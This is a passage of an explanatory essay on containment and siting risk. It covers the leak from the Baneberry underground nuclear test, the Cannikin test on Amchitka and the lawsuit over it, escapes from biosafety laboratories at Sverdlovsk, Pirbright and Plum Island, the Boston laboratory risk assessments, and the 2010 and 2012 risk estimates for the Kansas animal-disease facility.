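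The release contaminated more than 400 cars at the site, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Underground Nuclear Test That Didn’t Stay Underground*. The AEC said its workers' doses were within the limits. Two of the most exposed men later died of leukaemia, and their widows sued. The courts found the government negligent but not liable, and awarded no damages. Two cases are too few to determine whether the radiation caused the disease.

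The Atomic Energy Commission's *Environmental Statement -- Cannikin* (1971), published six months after Baneberry for a different test, explains that the AEC thought it knew the ground because two earlier bombs had stayed contained nearby. One was about 2,000 feet to the north and the other about as far to the east. The cavity from a 10-kiloton bomb is only about 120 feet in radius, so both tests were some 17 cavity radii away. Baneberry was in a small pocket of unusually wet rock that the earlier tests had not revealed. Water filled almost all the pores, leaving little empty space to cushion the explosion, so more of its force went into the ground. If the AEC had recognised this, it would have fired the bomb deeper or somewhere else.

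Later studies emphasized the weakness of the rock. *A scenario for the containment failure of Baneberry* found that over half the material around the bomb was montmorillonite, a soft clay, and concluded that no containment cage had formed. The Office of Technology Assessment listed two other likely contributors: a buried step of hard rock that reflected the shock wave, and a nearby fault that gave the gas a path. It still called the exact cause a mystery.

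Terhune and colleagues' calculations agreed with parts of the record. A report on the same work, *Calculational examination of the Baneberry event*, notes that the crack opened at the distance where the calculated sideways ground movement was greatest. But the researchers already knew how the test had turned out, and much of the geological data they needed came from investigations after the accident. Early calculations also simplified the site to one or two dimensions. *Three-dimensional Simulation of the Baneberry Nuclear Event* describes a later attempt to represent its complicated geology in full.

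Atomic Archive attributes the accident to the shaft's stemming and cap instead. The geological studies are more convincing because they account for the crack. If they are right, better stemming and a better cap would not have prevented the accident.

### The review panel

The AEC stopped testing for about six months and reorganised the committee that reviewed its plans. The new Containment Evaluation Panel, which had more experts on geology and groundwater, first met in March 1971. Before each test in a drilled shaft, the US Geological Survey now looked for features that had caused trouble before, such as faults, clay, water, nearby hard rock, and carbonate rock, which gives off carbon dioxide when heated. About 1 drilled hole in 25 was unsuitable for the planned test.

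Each panel member graded the plan separately. An A meant high confidence that the explosion would stay contained, a B meant lower but adequate confidence, and a C meant some doubt. Members had to ignore cost, schedule and the purpose of the test. The panel could only advise, but as of 1989 officials had never sought approval to fire a bomb if any member had given the plan a C.

The record improved a great deal. From the 1963 treaty to the end of 1970, 17 of roughly 225 announced tests leaked enough for instruments to detect outside the site, or about 1 in 13. From 1971 to 1988, only 2 of more than 200 did. Two others leaked detectably only within the site:

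| Test | Grades beforehand | Curies released | Detected outside the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor, 1971 | Six top grades | 360 | No |
| Diagonal Line, 1971 | All A except one B | 6,800 | Yes |
| Riola, 1980 | Eight A | 3,100 | Yes |
| Agrini, 1984 | Seven A, two B | 690 | No |

The panel's grades gave almost no warning of these four failures. The panel did expect gas to seep out after Diagonal Line, because of the carbonate rock, but thought nobody would detect it beyond the site. Riola had already been moved once because the panel rejected its first location. The bomb then exploded with only a small fraction of its expected yield, and a plug in the shaft failed. Small explosions are more likely to leak from a shaft because they may not form a proper containment cage, so planning for the largest possible yield doesn't protect against an unexpectedly small one.

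Still, the leaks were tiny. Leaks and deliberate releases from all the tests between 1971 and 1988 put about 54,000 curies into the air, less than 1% of Baneberry's total. Someone who stood at the point of highest exposure on the site boundary for every test would have received as much extra radiation as 32 minutes of ordinary background provides.

These figures omit other kinds of harm. In 1984, three hours after a tunnel test called Midas Myth, the ground above it collapsed and injured workers, one of whom later died of complications. Nobody had calculated the chance of a crater, because no tunnel test had ever produced one, although similar bombs exploded in shafts had. All nine panel members had given the test an A, and it counts as a success in the containment record because no radioactivity escaped.

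### Why Cannikin went to Alaska

Burying a bomb makes ground shaking worse, because more of the explosion's energy goes into the ground. In 1966, the AEC expected the military to want tests so large that the shaking could affect high-rise buildings in Las Vegas. It therefore needed another remote site, even though the bombs would be thousands of feet underground.

After screening, three candidates remained. One was near Cape Beaufort in northern Alaska, where caribou calved and the AEC would have to bring in almost everything by air. Another was in central Nevada, but a large explosion there might affect tall buildings in Las Vegas, Reno and Salt Lake City. The third was Amchitka, an Aleutian island with usable airfields from the Second World War and access by ship all year. The nearest populated places were military bases about 200 miles away. But the island was a wildlife refuge, and it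 lay in one of the most active earthquake zones in the world.

The AEC chose Amchitka. Two earlier tests there gave it some evidence about the site. Long Shot, an 80-kiloton test in 1965, was buried 2,350 feet down, well over the 1,724 feet the rule requires. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, still appeared in ponds above it about a month later, probably after seeping up the shaft and out through a break in the casing. The highest level was about a sixtieth of the limit for drinking water. Milrow, a 1-megaton test in 1969, was buried 4,000 feet down, exactly the depth the rule requires, and monitors had found no leak by 1971.

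Cannikin was much larger, at about 5 megatons, and was buried 5,875 feet down. The rule gives about 6,840 feet for that yield, so Cannikin was nearly 1,000 feet too shallow by that standard, although the rule summarised practice for much smaller bombs in Nevada. The AEC relied instead on its record of 13 earlier explosions of 200 kilotons or more, none of which had leaked. It also argued that Baneberry had no direct bearing on Cannikin, because engineers planned deep tests on the assumption that the rock was full of water. This was a fair reply about water, but the AEC also wrote that its scientists and engineers could not conceive of any process that would let radioactive material burst out.

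### The predictions for Amchitka

The AEC expected ground shaking similar to that from an earthquake of about magnitude 7. It considered an earthquake releasing more energy than the bomb "very unlikely" but could not rule one out. Its seismologists argued that an explosion would set off a large earthquake only if one was already imminent on a nearby fault. Milrow had produced a few hundred small aftershocks, which stopped after 37 hours.

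The AEC also pointed out that natural earthquakes of Cannikin's size were common around Amchitka, with almost a 1 in 100 chance of one in any two weeks, so any fault that a shock of that size could set off had probably slipped already. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a bomb strains the rock in much the same way as an earthquake does.

The AEC thought a damaging tsunami was even less likely. The explosion would raise too little of the sea floor to make a large wave by itself. In 1965, an earthquake of almost magnitude 8 within 30 miles of Amchitka had sent no significant waves to Japan or Hawaii.

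The slowest pathway was groundwater. The AEC estimated how long tritium would take to reach the sea under three sets of assumptions:

| How the water moves | Time to reach the sea | Tritium on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly, from the deep cavity through the rock (most likely) | 1,000 years or more | Below the natural background |
| Heat lifts some of it up the chimney, and it leaves through looser rock | Over 100 years | About the drinking-water limit |
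| It mixes completely and flows only through connected cracks (least likely) | About 3 years | About 1,200 times the limit |

Even in the third case, it expected seawater to dilute the tritium about 100,000 times within a few hours.

### The court case

Eight environmental groups sued about four months before the test. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), they argued mainly that the AEC's environmental statement did not comply with a new law. They also cited the test ban treaty, wildlife laws and the constitutional rights of people the explosion might endanger. The Aleut League sued separately in Alaska.

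The groups' best evidence was a government memo, which Justice William Douglas described in a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. Russell Train, chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, wrote that a series of smaller shocks might cause very large earthquakes, so Cannikin could push the rock past a threshold. He also noted that waste water pumped underground near Denver had set off earthquakes on a dormant fault. Cannikin would raise underground water pressure too, which cast doubt on the claim that it could trigger only an earthquake that was already about to happen.

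Train relied on US Geological Survey calculations for groundwater. As Douglas read his memo, Train thought it likely that water with perhaps 100,000 times the permitted radioactivity would reach the sea within ten years. That is about 80 times the concentration in the AEC's worst case. The AEC knew of the Survey's view but left it out of its environmental statement. Train's memo became public only days before the test.

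On 5 October, an appeals court overturned a ruling that had favoured the AEC, holding that the environmental statement had to mention responsible opposing views. But on 6 November the Supreme Court refused to stop the test, and the AEC fired the bomb the same day. The three dissenting justices wanted time to decide whether the AEC had obeyed the law, which was a separate question from whether the test would be safe.

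### What happened on the island

No great earthquake or tsunami followed. The explosion shook the ground about as strongly as expected, and there was a series of small tremors afterward. Within two days the surface collapsed, and the hollow later became a lake.

This outcome is consistent with the AEC's forecast but weak evidence for it. If the chance of a large earthquake had been 1 in 20, far more than most people would accept, there would still have been a 19 in 20 chance of avoiding one. Opponents only needed to argue that the AEC had not shown that the risk was small enough, not that a disaster was likely.

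The AEC had predicted that the pressure wave in the water would harm between 20 and 100 sea otters, but biologists later estimated that the explosion killed between 700 and 2,000.

Monitoring has so far found no sign that Cannikin is leaking into the sea. In 2004, university researchers sampled fish, birds and seaweed around the island and found no radioactivity they could attribute to the tests at levels that would make seafood unsafe. The Department of Energy has kept sampling every few years. These results count against the prediction of a highly radioactive discharge within ten years, although a small seep on the sea floor would be easy to miss.

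They can't confirm the forecast of 1,000 years, but even a much shorter delay helps with tritium, which loses half its radioactivity every 12.3 years. By 2026, less than 5% of Cannikin's tritium was left. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so safety depends on the hardened rock continuing to hold it.

### When the barrier fails

A barrier can work almost perfectly in test after test and then fail suddenly. The Baneberry test released over 120 times as much radioactivity as all the American underground tests of the next 18 years combined. The average leak is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends mainly on the chance of another Baneberry. That chance is hard to estimate because even if each test had a 1% chance of a similar failure, 200 tests in a row would still pass without one about 13% of the time.

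Distance protects less completely than burial, but its protection doesn't usually disappear all at once. After the rock failed at Baneberry, the cloud still thinned as it crossed a sparsely populated desert. Distance did nothing for the workers on the site, who depended on the barrier. The same was true of the roughly 200 people who stayed on Amchitka, 23 miles from the bomb, during Cannikin.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a worst case for Nevada, in which an underground test of a 150-kiloton bomb, the largest then allowed, broke through the surface. About 150 million curies might escape, as much as from a 15-kiloton explosion above ground. People downwind would then rely on distance and weather for protection, as people there did in the 1950s. The same bomb might be just as likely to stay contained under a city, but the residents would have no such protection if it didn't.

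Officials kept relying on distance even when the last barrier held. During a 1986 tunnel test called Mighty Oak, radioactive gas broke through two of three nested barriers. The third stopped it, but crews needed to clear the gas from the tunnel. Starting 12 days after the explosion, they released 36,000 curies in stages over about four weeks, waiting each time for weather that would disperse the gas over thinly populated land.

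## Should high-containment laboratories be remote?

A pathogen can multiply after it escapes, so biologists can't count on distance to weaken it the way distance weakens fallout. They rely mainly on containment, and many of them work in the middle of cities.

In early 2023, 51 laboratories were operating at the highest biosafety level, according to Medical Brief. About 75% of them were in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). Including laboratories planned or under construction, there were 69 in 27 countries, 10 more than two years earlier (King's College London, *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens*, 2023).

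There are four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that pose little danger. The US National Institutes of Health's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) describes level 2 as suitable for moderate hazards and level 3 for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled. Level 4 is for exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening infection. At that level, workers typically wear suits supplied with pressurized air. The rooms are kept at lower pressure than their surroundings, so a leak draws air in, and exhaust air passes through fine filters.

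Level 4 pathogens are not always the greatest threat to a city. The National Research Council (2007), which advises the American government on science, explained that pathogens are placed in level 4 because they are deadly and have no treatment, "not because they are highly infectious". Ebola is a level 4 virus, while SARS and the 1918 influenza are level 3, so a count of level 4 sites leaves out many of the places where a contagious disease could escape. Nobody has a comprehensive list of level 3 laboratories, according to CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*.

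### Air

In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases from inhaled spores and 68 deaths. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

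Meselson and colleagues (1994) found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the plant to the southern edge of the city, about 4 km away. Livestock died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 km from the plant. The strip lay along the wind direction on 2 April, and most people who lived equally close to the plant in other directions did not fall ill.

The plant may have released only a few milligrams of spores. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the number of victims depended on how many people were under the plume. This makes Sverdlovsk about the best case for remote siting. The same accident in empty country would have spared most of the victims, although livestock died even 50 km away.

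We can use foot-and-mouth disease to compare distance with filters. It spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and sheep but does not threaten human health. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Kingsbury, 2008) presents findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An infected pig breathes out about 400 million virus particles a day, and about 10 can infect a cow.

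Suppose that the air from one pig's room escapes unfiltered for a whole day in overcast weather. A cow directly downwind breathes in roughly 150 cubic metres of air a day. Using the plume figures for class D weather given earlier, it would inhale about 20 particles at 1 km and 0.6 at 10 km. Sixteen pigs would bring the dose at 10 km back up to 10. (The calculation overstates the danger, since some virus dies on the way and the wind rarely holds steady all day.)

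One good filter stops at least 99.97% of fine particles, which cuts the dose by a factor of more than 3,000. Increasing the distance from 1 km to 10 km cuts it by a factor of 33. However, a filter gives no protection if someone has removed it.

### Drains, vehicles and animals

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farmland in Surrey, England, four miles from the Pirbright laboratories, a site shared by a government-funded institute and the pharmaceutical company Merial. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concluded in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) that live virus could have entered the drains. It also concluded that the virus had probably leaked into the soil through damaged pipes (VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007)), but it could not identify the exact source within the site (4NI's *Foot-And-Mouth Report Blames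 Leaky Drains* (2007)).

Vehicles probably carried contaminated soil off the site, since the drains alone don't explain how the virus travelled four miles. The regulator's chief executive said the laboratories had not adequately controlled the movement of people and vehicles (The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source*).

Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* quotes the minister responsible as blaming an "unhappy combination" of weak drains, heavy rain, building work and vehicle movements. These causes were probably not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of the accident. Heavy rain can both overload a drain and turn a building site to mud, and building work brings lorries. The parties had also argued for years over who was responsible for one of the pipes.

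Distance protects less against pathogens carried on vehicles than against airborne ones, because mud on a tyre isn't steadily diluted as it travels. The risk depends on whether vehicles go from the laboratory to places with susceptible animals. Surrounding water can stop that traffic, which is the main argument for putting animal-disease laboratories on islands.

The United States has studied foot-and-mouth disease since the 1950s on Plum Island, an 840-acre federal island off Long Island, New York. In September 1978, the virus infected clean animals in a holding area outside the laboratory compound. Investigators never established the route for certain. They suspected that the virus escaped the laboratory through faulty air pressure near the incinerator, badly maintained filters, or water seeping past a temporary construction barrier. Workers then probably carried it to the animals.

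Kingsbury attributed all the known deficiencies to human error rather than inadequate technology. For example, staff had failed to test new filters, and builders had removed one barrier before putting up its replacement. People can make the same mistakes in a new building.

The virus did not reach the mainland, which has had no outbreak since 1929. The island's isolation was probably much of the reason, since there were no farms next to the compound and no lorries driving from it to cattle markets. But workers went home to the mainland, so containment also depended on rules about what they did there. Laboratories usually require anyone who has been near the live virus to stay away from susceptible animals for five to seven days, because people can carry it in their noses and lungs.

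The Government Accountability Office listed 14 known or suspected releases of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories and vaccine plants in eight countries between 1960 and 2007. That is about one every three and a half years worldwide. The list can't be used to calculate the risk per laboratory because it doesn't include how many were operating. Plum Island's records describe several occasions when the virus infected animals inside the compound that weren't meant to be exposed. In 1987, for instance, this probably happened because fluid leaked from carcasses being moved down a corridor.

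In laboratories that work with large animals such as cows, the walls of the room are the first barrier against escape, because the animals need space to move. Researchers can handle a test tube inside a sealed cabinet, which makes the walls the second barrier. Workers also touch the infected animals directly.

A pathogen could also get out through an escaped animal or insect, and in that case a rural site can be worse than an urban one. NIH concluded that 5 of the 13 pathogens it considered for a laboratory in Boston could establish themselves in local animals, insects or soil. This would be harder in central Boston than in the countryside, because fewer of the animals that carry disease live in the city.

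The right location depends on what the pathogen infects. Canada studies foot-and-mouth disease in downtown Winnipeg, where people surround the laboratory but cattle and pigs, which the virus infects, are unlikely to live nearby. A laboratory on open farmland would have few human neighbours but could be much more dangerous, because livestock might be close by.

### Infected workers

In spring 2004, two researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. One, a graduate student, travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui, hundreds of miles away. Her mother, who had cared for her, died. A nurse who treated her in Beijing also fell ill and passed the virus to others. In all, nine people were infected.

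Investigators thought the most likely source was virus that staff had taken out of the containment laboratory without fully killing it. Infected staff then carried the virus off the site when they went home, without any breach of a wall or filter.

As in the invented example of the infected worker, distance alone does almost nothing here, because SARS usually takes two to ten days to cause symptoms, longer than almost any journey home. Quarantining staff after each period of work would have helped much more, and so would suspecting SARS sooner when a virology student fell ill. The authorities did not announce the outbreak until nearly a month after her first symptoms.

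A remote laboratory can make quarantine easier if staff live on site and leave only occasionally. But this protection comes from restricting staff travel, and most laboratories would struggle to recruit people on those terms. If staff commute daily, a rural site has little advantage over a city in preventing infected workers from spreading a pathogen.

### The arguments for each location

The strongest evidence for remote sites comes from livestock disease. Most of the experts interviewed by the Government Accountability Office thought that an island gave additional protection because it could stop a release from spreading along roads and might reduce how much virus reached the mainland by air. They did not think it made a release less likely. Denmark and Germany both kept their foot-and-mouth laboratories on islands when they replaced old buildings, even though they could have used modern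 containment on the mainland. A road now connects the German island to the mainland, which weakens the barrier. Australia built one of the most sophisticated laboratories in the world near Melbourne but pays laboratories abroad to do its work with live foot-and-mouth virus.

Distance also allows time to warn people or move animals indoors after a release into the air. If the disease spreads between people, the delay lasts only until the first infected person leaves the area.

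Cities have hospitals that can isolate a sick worker and laboratories that can identify the infection quickly. Boston also has an emergency operations centre and an office that plans how to distribute medicines in an outbreak. The two less populated places NIH considered as alternatives had neither. Researchers also want to work near universities and other specialists, which NIH gave as a reason for choosing Boston.

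These advantages are most relevant when a worker is infected, which is when distance helps least, but they don't guarantee containment. Beijing had excellent hospitals and many people who knew about SARS, but the student still infected a nurse. A hospital can only isolate a patient quickly if somebody tells the staff where the patient works.

The argument that accessible laboratories are easier to maintain is weaker. Pirbright is about 30 miles from London and could presumably get contractors easily, yet its drains deteriorated while the parties disagreed about a pipe. Plum Island's filters were in poor condition too. Repairs may cost more on an island, but the condition of the equipment at both sites seems to have depended on whether managers paid for maintenance and checked it.

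Supporters of the move to the mainland also pointed to the level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, which operates safely in a large city. Kingsbury objected that the Atlanta laboratory handles pathogens inside cabinets, has no large animals, and works with pathogens that spread much less easily than foot-and-mouth virus. These differences are a good reason not to use Atlanta as evidence about cattle, but they don't count against putting a laboratory like Atlanta's in a city.

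Governments seldom set a minimum distance between high-containment laboratories and towns. American law has long restricted live foot-and-mouth virus to a coastal island unless the agriculture secretary permits work on the mainland, and in 2008 Congress told the secretary to issue such a permit for the laboratory replacing Plum Island (Congressional Research Service's *The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility*). An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 restricts federal funding for certain dangerous experiments on pathogens. Its restrictions depend on the country where the work takes place and the quality of oversight there, but not on the laboratory's distance from a town.

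### The Boston laboratory

The most thorough attempt to compare an urban site with less populated ones concerned a laboratory at Boston University. In 2003, NIH gave the university $128 million to build it in the South End, beside the Roxbury neighbourhood. Residents sued, and in 2006 a state court ruled that an environmental report on the project was inadequate, partly because it did not cover the escape of a contagious pathogen or whether an escape would do less harm in a less crowded place.

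NIH tried again in 2007, comparing Boston's South End with Tyngsborough, a Massachusetts suburb, and Peterborough, a small town in New Hampshire. It concluded that the South End was at least as safe as the alternatives, according to Boston University's *Scientists fault report on NEIDL*. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review the draft, and the council's committee called the analysis "not sound and credible".

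The main problem was the choice of diseases. Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity. NIH had used three diseases that spread directly between people (Ebola, monkeypox and Sabia fever), and for all of them R was close to 1 or below it. When R is below 1, the average outbreak that starts from one case has a total of

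1 ÷ (1 − R) cases.

Suppose a disease has an R of 0.2 in a small town and 0.3 in a city, where crowding raises it by half. The average outbreak would be 1.25 cases in the town and 1.43 in the city. If R were instead 1.2 in the town and 1.8 in the city, the proportional difference would be the same, but the tenth round of infection would produce about 6 new cases in the town and 357 in the city. These values are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody intervenes or becomes immune. By choosing diseases that barely spread, NIH made any effect of location very hard to detect.

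Other assumptions had a similar effect. For monkeypox, NIH assumed that the first patient would infect 8.3% of contacts but that later patients would infect only 0.03%. The committee could find no justification for this 276-fold drop, which made modeled outbreaks almost always end after a few infections. The model also seemed to omit much of what makes a city different from a village. NIH appeared to give everyone about ten contacts at work and in places such as shops, wherever they lived, and assumed that people would travel to and from the laboratory by private vehicle.

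The fourth disease, Rift Valley fever, spreads through mosquitoes and livestock. NIH found it more dangerous at the suburban and rural sites than in Boston, but it had assumed there were cattle only at those two sites. The committee wondered whether anyone had checked for live animal markets in Boston.

The committee thought the risk might be low at all three sites, including Boston, but said NIH had not done the analysis needed to compare them.

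### The 2012 comparison

NIH hired the consulting firm Tetra Tech and spent four more years on a new assessment, which ran to over 2,700 pages and covered 13 pathogens, including SARS and the 1918 influenza. In the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010), the earlier critics approved the choice of pathogens and the general plan, though they had not yet seen any results.

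The analysts began with about 300 possible accidents and chose a few to represent the rest. They estimated how often each would happen, how much of the pathogen people would receive, and how far an infection would spread. For a needlestick, they assumed that the worker would not notice or report it and would certainly become infected. The table also gives the chance of each event over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years.

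| Event | Estimated frequency | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected through an unreported needlestick | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | 0.5% to 39% |
| A worker passes 1918 influenza to at least one other person | Once in 550 to 16,000 years | 0.3% to 9% |
| 1918 influenza infects more than 1,000 people | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | 0.005% to 0.5% |
| An earthquake destroys the building and releases the pathogens | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | 0.005% to 0.5% |

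The earthquake would do little harm through infection. The nearest members of the public would be behind a fence about 100 feet away, and NIH estimated that they would inhale less than one bacterium or virus particle on average, except in the case of Rift Valley fever virus. The laboratory would hold only small quantities of pathogens, and most would stay in the rubble. Because the release would be so small, moving the laboratory miles away would add little protection. Sverdlovsk was different because the plant was producing anthrax and blew the spores out through a vent.

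NIH summarized the risk by saying that the public was unlikely to suffer any infections in 50 years. That is a fair description of a 9% chance, but 9% is quite a high chance of starting the spread of a strain that once caused a pandemic, even if most such chains of infection would die out.

The accident record can't narrow these figures much. Saris (2013) describes the best data the analysts had in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*, the federal court ruling on the project. Five level 4 laboratories had recorded no infections in 700,000 hours of work. Even with a true rate of one infection per 233,000 hours, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a laboratory whose staff spent 20,000 hours a year at level 4 would have an infection about every 12 years. Three level 3 laboratories recorded five infections in 3.2 million hours, but four of them caused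 no symptoms, so an infection could plausibly go unreported.

NIH found that the risk was "generally slightly greater" in Boston than at the other two sites, but that the ranges overlapped considerably. NIH's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013) described the difference as not statistically significant and confirmed the funding.

The overlap is weak evidence that the sites are equally safe. Much of the uncertainty was about accidents inside the laboratory, most of which the analysts assumed would be equally frequent at every site. If needlesticks turned out to be ten times as common as expected, the risk would rise tenfold at all three sites, and the ratio between them would stay the same. One site could therefore be consistently twice as dangerous as another even if their ranges overlapped heavily. To compare the sites properly, we need the range for the ratio of their risks.

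The totals were similar because many people in Tyngsborough and Peterborough commute, so an infected worker there could start a chain of infections among people who lived elsewhere. The analysts estimated a somewhat lower risk for local residents at those sites, but more of the total fell on people in other towns.

This supports the argument that distance does little to stop an infected worker, but the comparison was limited. The 2007 committee thought that NIH had considered these three sites because Boston University owned property at each. None was an island or a place where staff would live between shifts. NIH compared a city with two commuter towns, so its result is weak evidence about a site that is actually isolated.

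A few risks did differ between the sites. An aircraft was more likely to hit the Boston building because Logan Airport is nearby. In a separate assessment of deliberate attacks, Boston scored highest as a terrorist target in one comparison because of its population. Its analysts considered insiders a greater threat than outsiders and concluded that, with better security, the risk would be essentially the same anywhere. The residents could not test this conclusion because NIH gave the assessment to the court under seal.

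The residents also objected that the laboratory would burden a neighbourhood with many poor and minority inhabitants. Within 10 km of the Boston site, 51% of census tracts had a larger minority population than the national average, compared with 22% around Tyngsborough and none around Peterborough. NIH answered that nobody would be disproportionately affected because the risks at the three sites were so similar. That answer depends on the same comparison between sites, and it doesn't address who would bear the remaining risk, however small.

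In September 2013, Judge Patti Saris ruled for NIH. She called the residents' concerns about putting the laboratory in a crowded neighbourhood understandable, but found that NIH had taken the "hard look" at the consequences of its choice that the law required. She did not have to decide whether Boston was the safest place for the laboratory.

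## How likely was an escape from the Kansas animal-disease laboratory?

In January 2009, the US Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, which would replace the Plum Island laboratory. Scientists there would study live foot-and-mouth virus in the middle of cattle country. The department's 2010 risk estimates imply a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would start an outbreak within 50 years. In 2012, its analysts put the chance of an escape over the same period at 0.11%.

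### Why Kansas?

DHS began looking for a site in January 2006, and groups that included universities and state agencies competed for the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service (2007) listed the groups that survived the first round. By then DHS had five mainland finalists, in Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina and Texas, with Plum Island as a sixth option. It had judged the bids on four criteria: nearby research, the local workforce, the practicalities of building and running the laboratory, and community acceptance. The number of cattle nearby was not a criterion. DHS considered safety afterwards, in an environmental impact statement and a threat assessment covering all six sites.

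States wanted the laboratory. Kansas committed $105 million in matching funds and $35 million for research, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*, and Kansas State University expected the state's economy to gain $3.5 billion over 20 years.

The site is in a corner of the university's campus, next to the veterinary college. This location was an advantage in the competition. The National Research Council's *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors* explains that it was meant to help scientists at the two places work together. But it also puts animals that can catch foot-and-mouth disease beside the laboratory, and some of them go home with their owners after treatment and could carry the virus with them.

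About 9.5% of American cattle, roughly 9 million animals, lived within 200 miles of the Kansas site. In Winnipeg, the nearest susceptible farm animals are 8 to 10 km from the laboratory. That laboratory typically has no more than eight animals infected with foot-and-mouth disease at a time.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had objected to the move before DHS picked Kansas. Kingsbury, testifying for GAO in 2008, told Congress that DHS had no study of its own showing that the work was safe on the mainland. DHS relied on a 2002 study for the Department of Agriculture, which assessed only whether the work was technically feasible. Kingsbury argued that human error can make a technically feasible laboratory unsafe. The 2002 study also left out the history of escapes and gave little attention to the special problems of large animals.

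After DHS chose Manhattan, Kansas, the GAO criticised how the environmental impact statement had assessed the spread of a plume of escaped virus and the cost of an outbreak. Congress then withheld construction money until DHS had analysed the risk at Manhattan and the National Research Council had reviewed the analysis. This was a useful check on the building and could show that Kansas was dangerous. But it came after the site competition and covered only the winner, so it could not show whether Georgia or Plum Island would have been safer.

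### The 2010 estimate

Congress wanted to know how far the virus could disperse after a laboratory spill, how the disease would spread among animals, and what it would cost. The analysts began with scenarios in which the virus left the laboratory in the air, in liquid or solid waste, or on contaminated objects such as clothing and equipment (fomites). They estimated the risk of each scenario with a partly numerical method simpler than a full event tree.

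The analysts modeled airborne virus with a program called SCIPUFF, which treats a release as a series of puffs and follows each one as the wind changes, whereas the plume equation assumes a steady wind. They assumed that any dose above 0.1 plaque-forming units, a measure of infectious virus, would infect an animal. They used a second program to simulate how the disease would spread among herds while officials tried to stop it, and fed the results into an economic calculation.

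Long-distance spread through the air mattered less than infection of cattle close to the laboratory. The two most dangerous scenarios involved virus leaving on contaminated objects and in the airways of workers who had not worn respirators.

DHS concluded that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of foot-and-mouth disease arriving from elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* rejected this because DHS had never estimated that chance. DHS also hadn't added up its own risk estimates over the laboratory's lifetime. The reviewers did, and found a nearly 70% chance over 50 years that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

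We can convert 70% into an annual probability, p, by assuming that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through all 50 years without an outbreak is then

(1 − p)^50 = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

and so

p = 1 − 0.30^(1/50) = 0.024, or about 2.4% a year.

A 70% chance of at least one outbreak in 50 years corresponds to about one outbreak every 42 years. Dividing 70% by 50 gives an annual risk of 1.4%, which is too low because a 50-year period with two or three outbreaks counts only once towards the 70%. At that annual risk, the chance of at least one outbreak in 50 years would be only about 51%.

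The reviewers thought the true risk could be significantly higher. The analysts had left out the cleaning of the animal pens, which staff normally wash every day. Washing throws virus into the air and puts an extra load on the filters. James Roth, a veterinary professor at Iowa State University who served on the review committee, said the washing would produce much larger emissions than DHS had assumed, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010).

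The cost estimate was also optimistic. The analysts limited the simulated outbreak to seven states and counted only animal movements through sales barns, where farmers buy and sell cattle. They left out deer, wild pigs and sheep. The reviewers did not believe the analysts' assumption that officials could find and cull 120 to 720 herds a day.

### The 2012 estimate

Congress told DHS to revise the analysis and again withheld construction money until a second review was complete. The new estimate was far lower:

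| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Escape that causes an outbreak | Accidental release of virus |
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Main causes | Contaminated objects; workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. The actual drop may be larger, because not every release would start an outbreak.

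The change looks even larger if we separate operational accidents from natural disasters. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reported that the analysts had found earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to cause a release than operational accidents. By that estimate, operational accidents make up about 1/21 of the total risk, or roughly one release in 970,000 years. In 2010, two operational scenarios alone had accounted for a 2.4% chance of release per year, so the estimate for operational accidents fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

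Supporters attributed the fall to changes in the building's design, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). The plans, now 65% complete, included a hardened zone meant to withstand 228-mile-an-hour winds and flying debris. The reviewers considered the plans sound and accepted that better design might explain some of the fall. But hardening wouldn't stop virus from leaving on a worker's clothes, the kind of pathway that had contributed most to the risk in 2010. The analysts didn't seem to have accounted for the hardening even in their tornado calculation.

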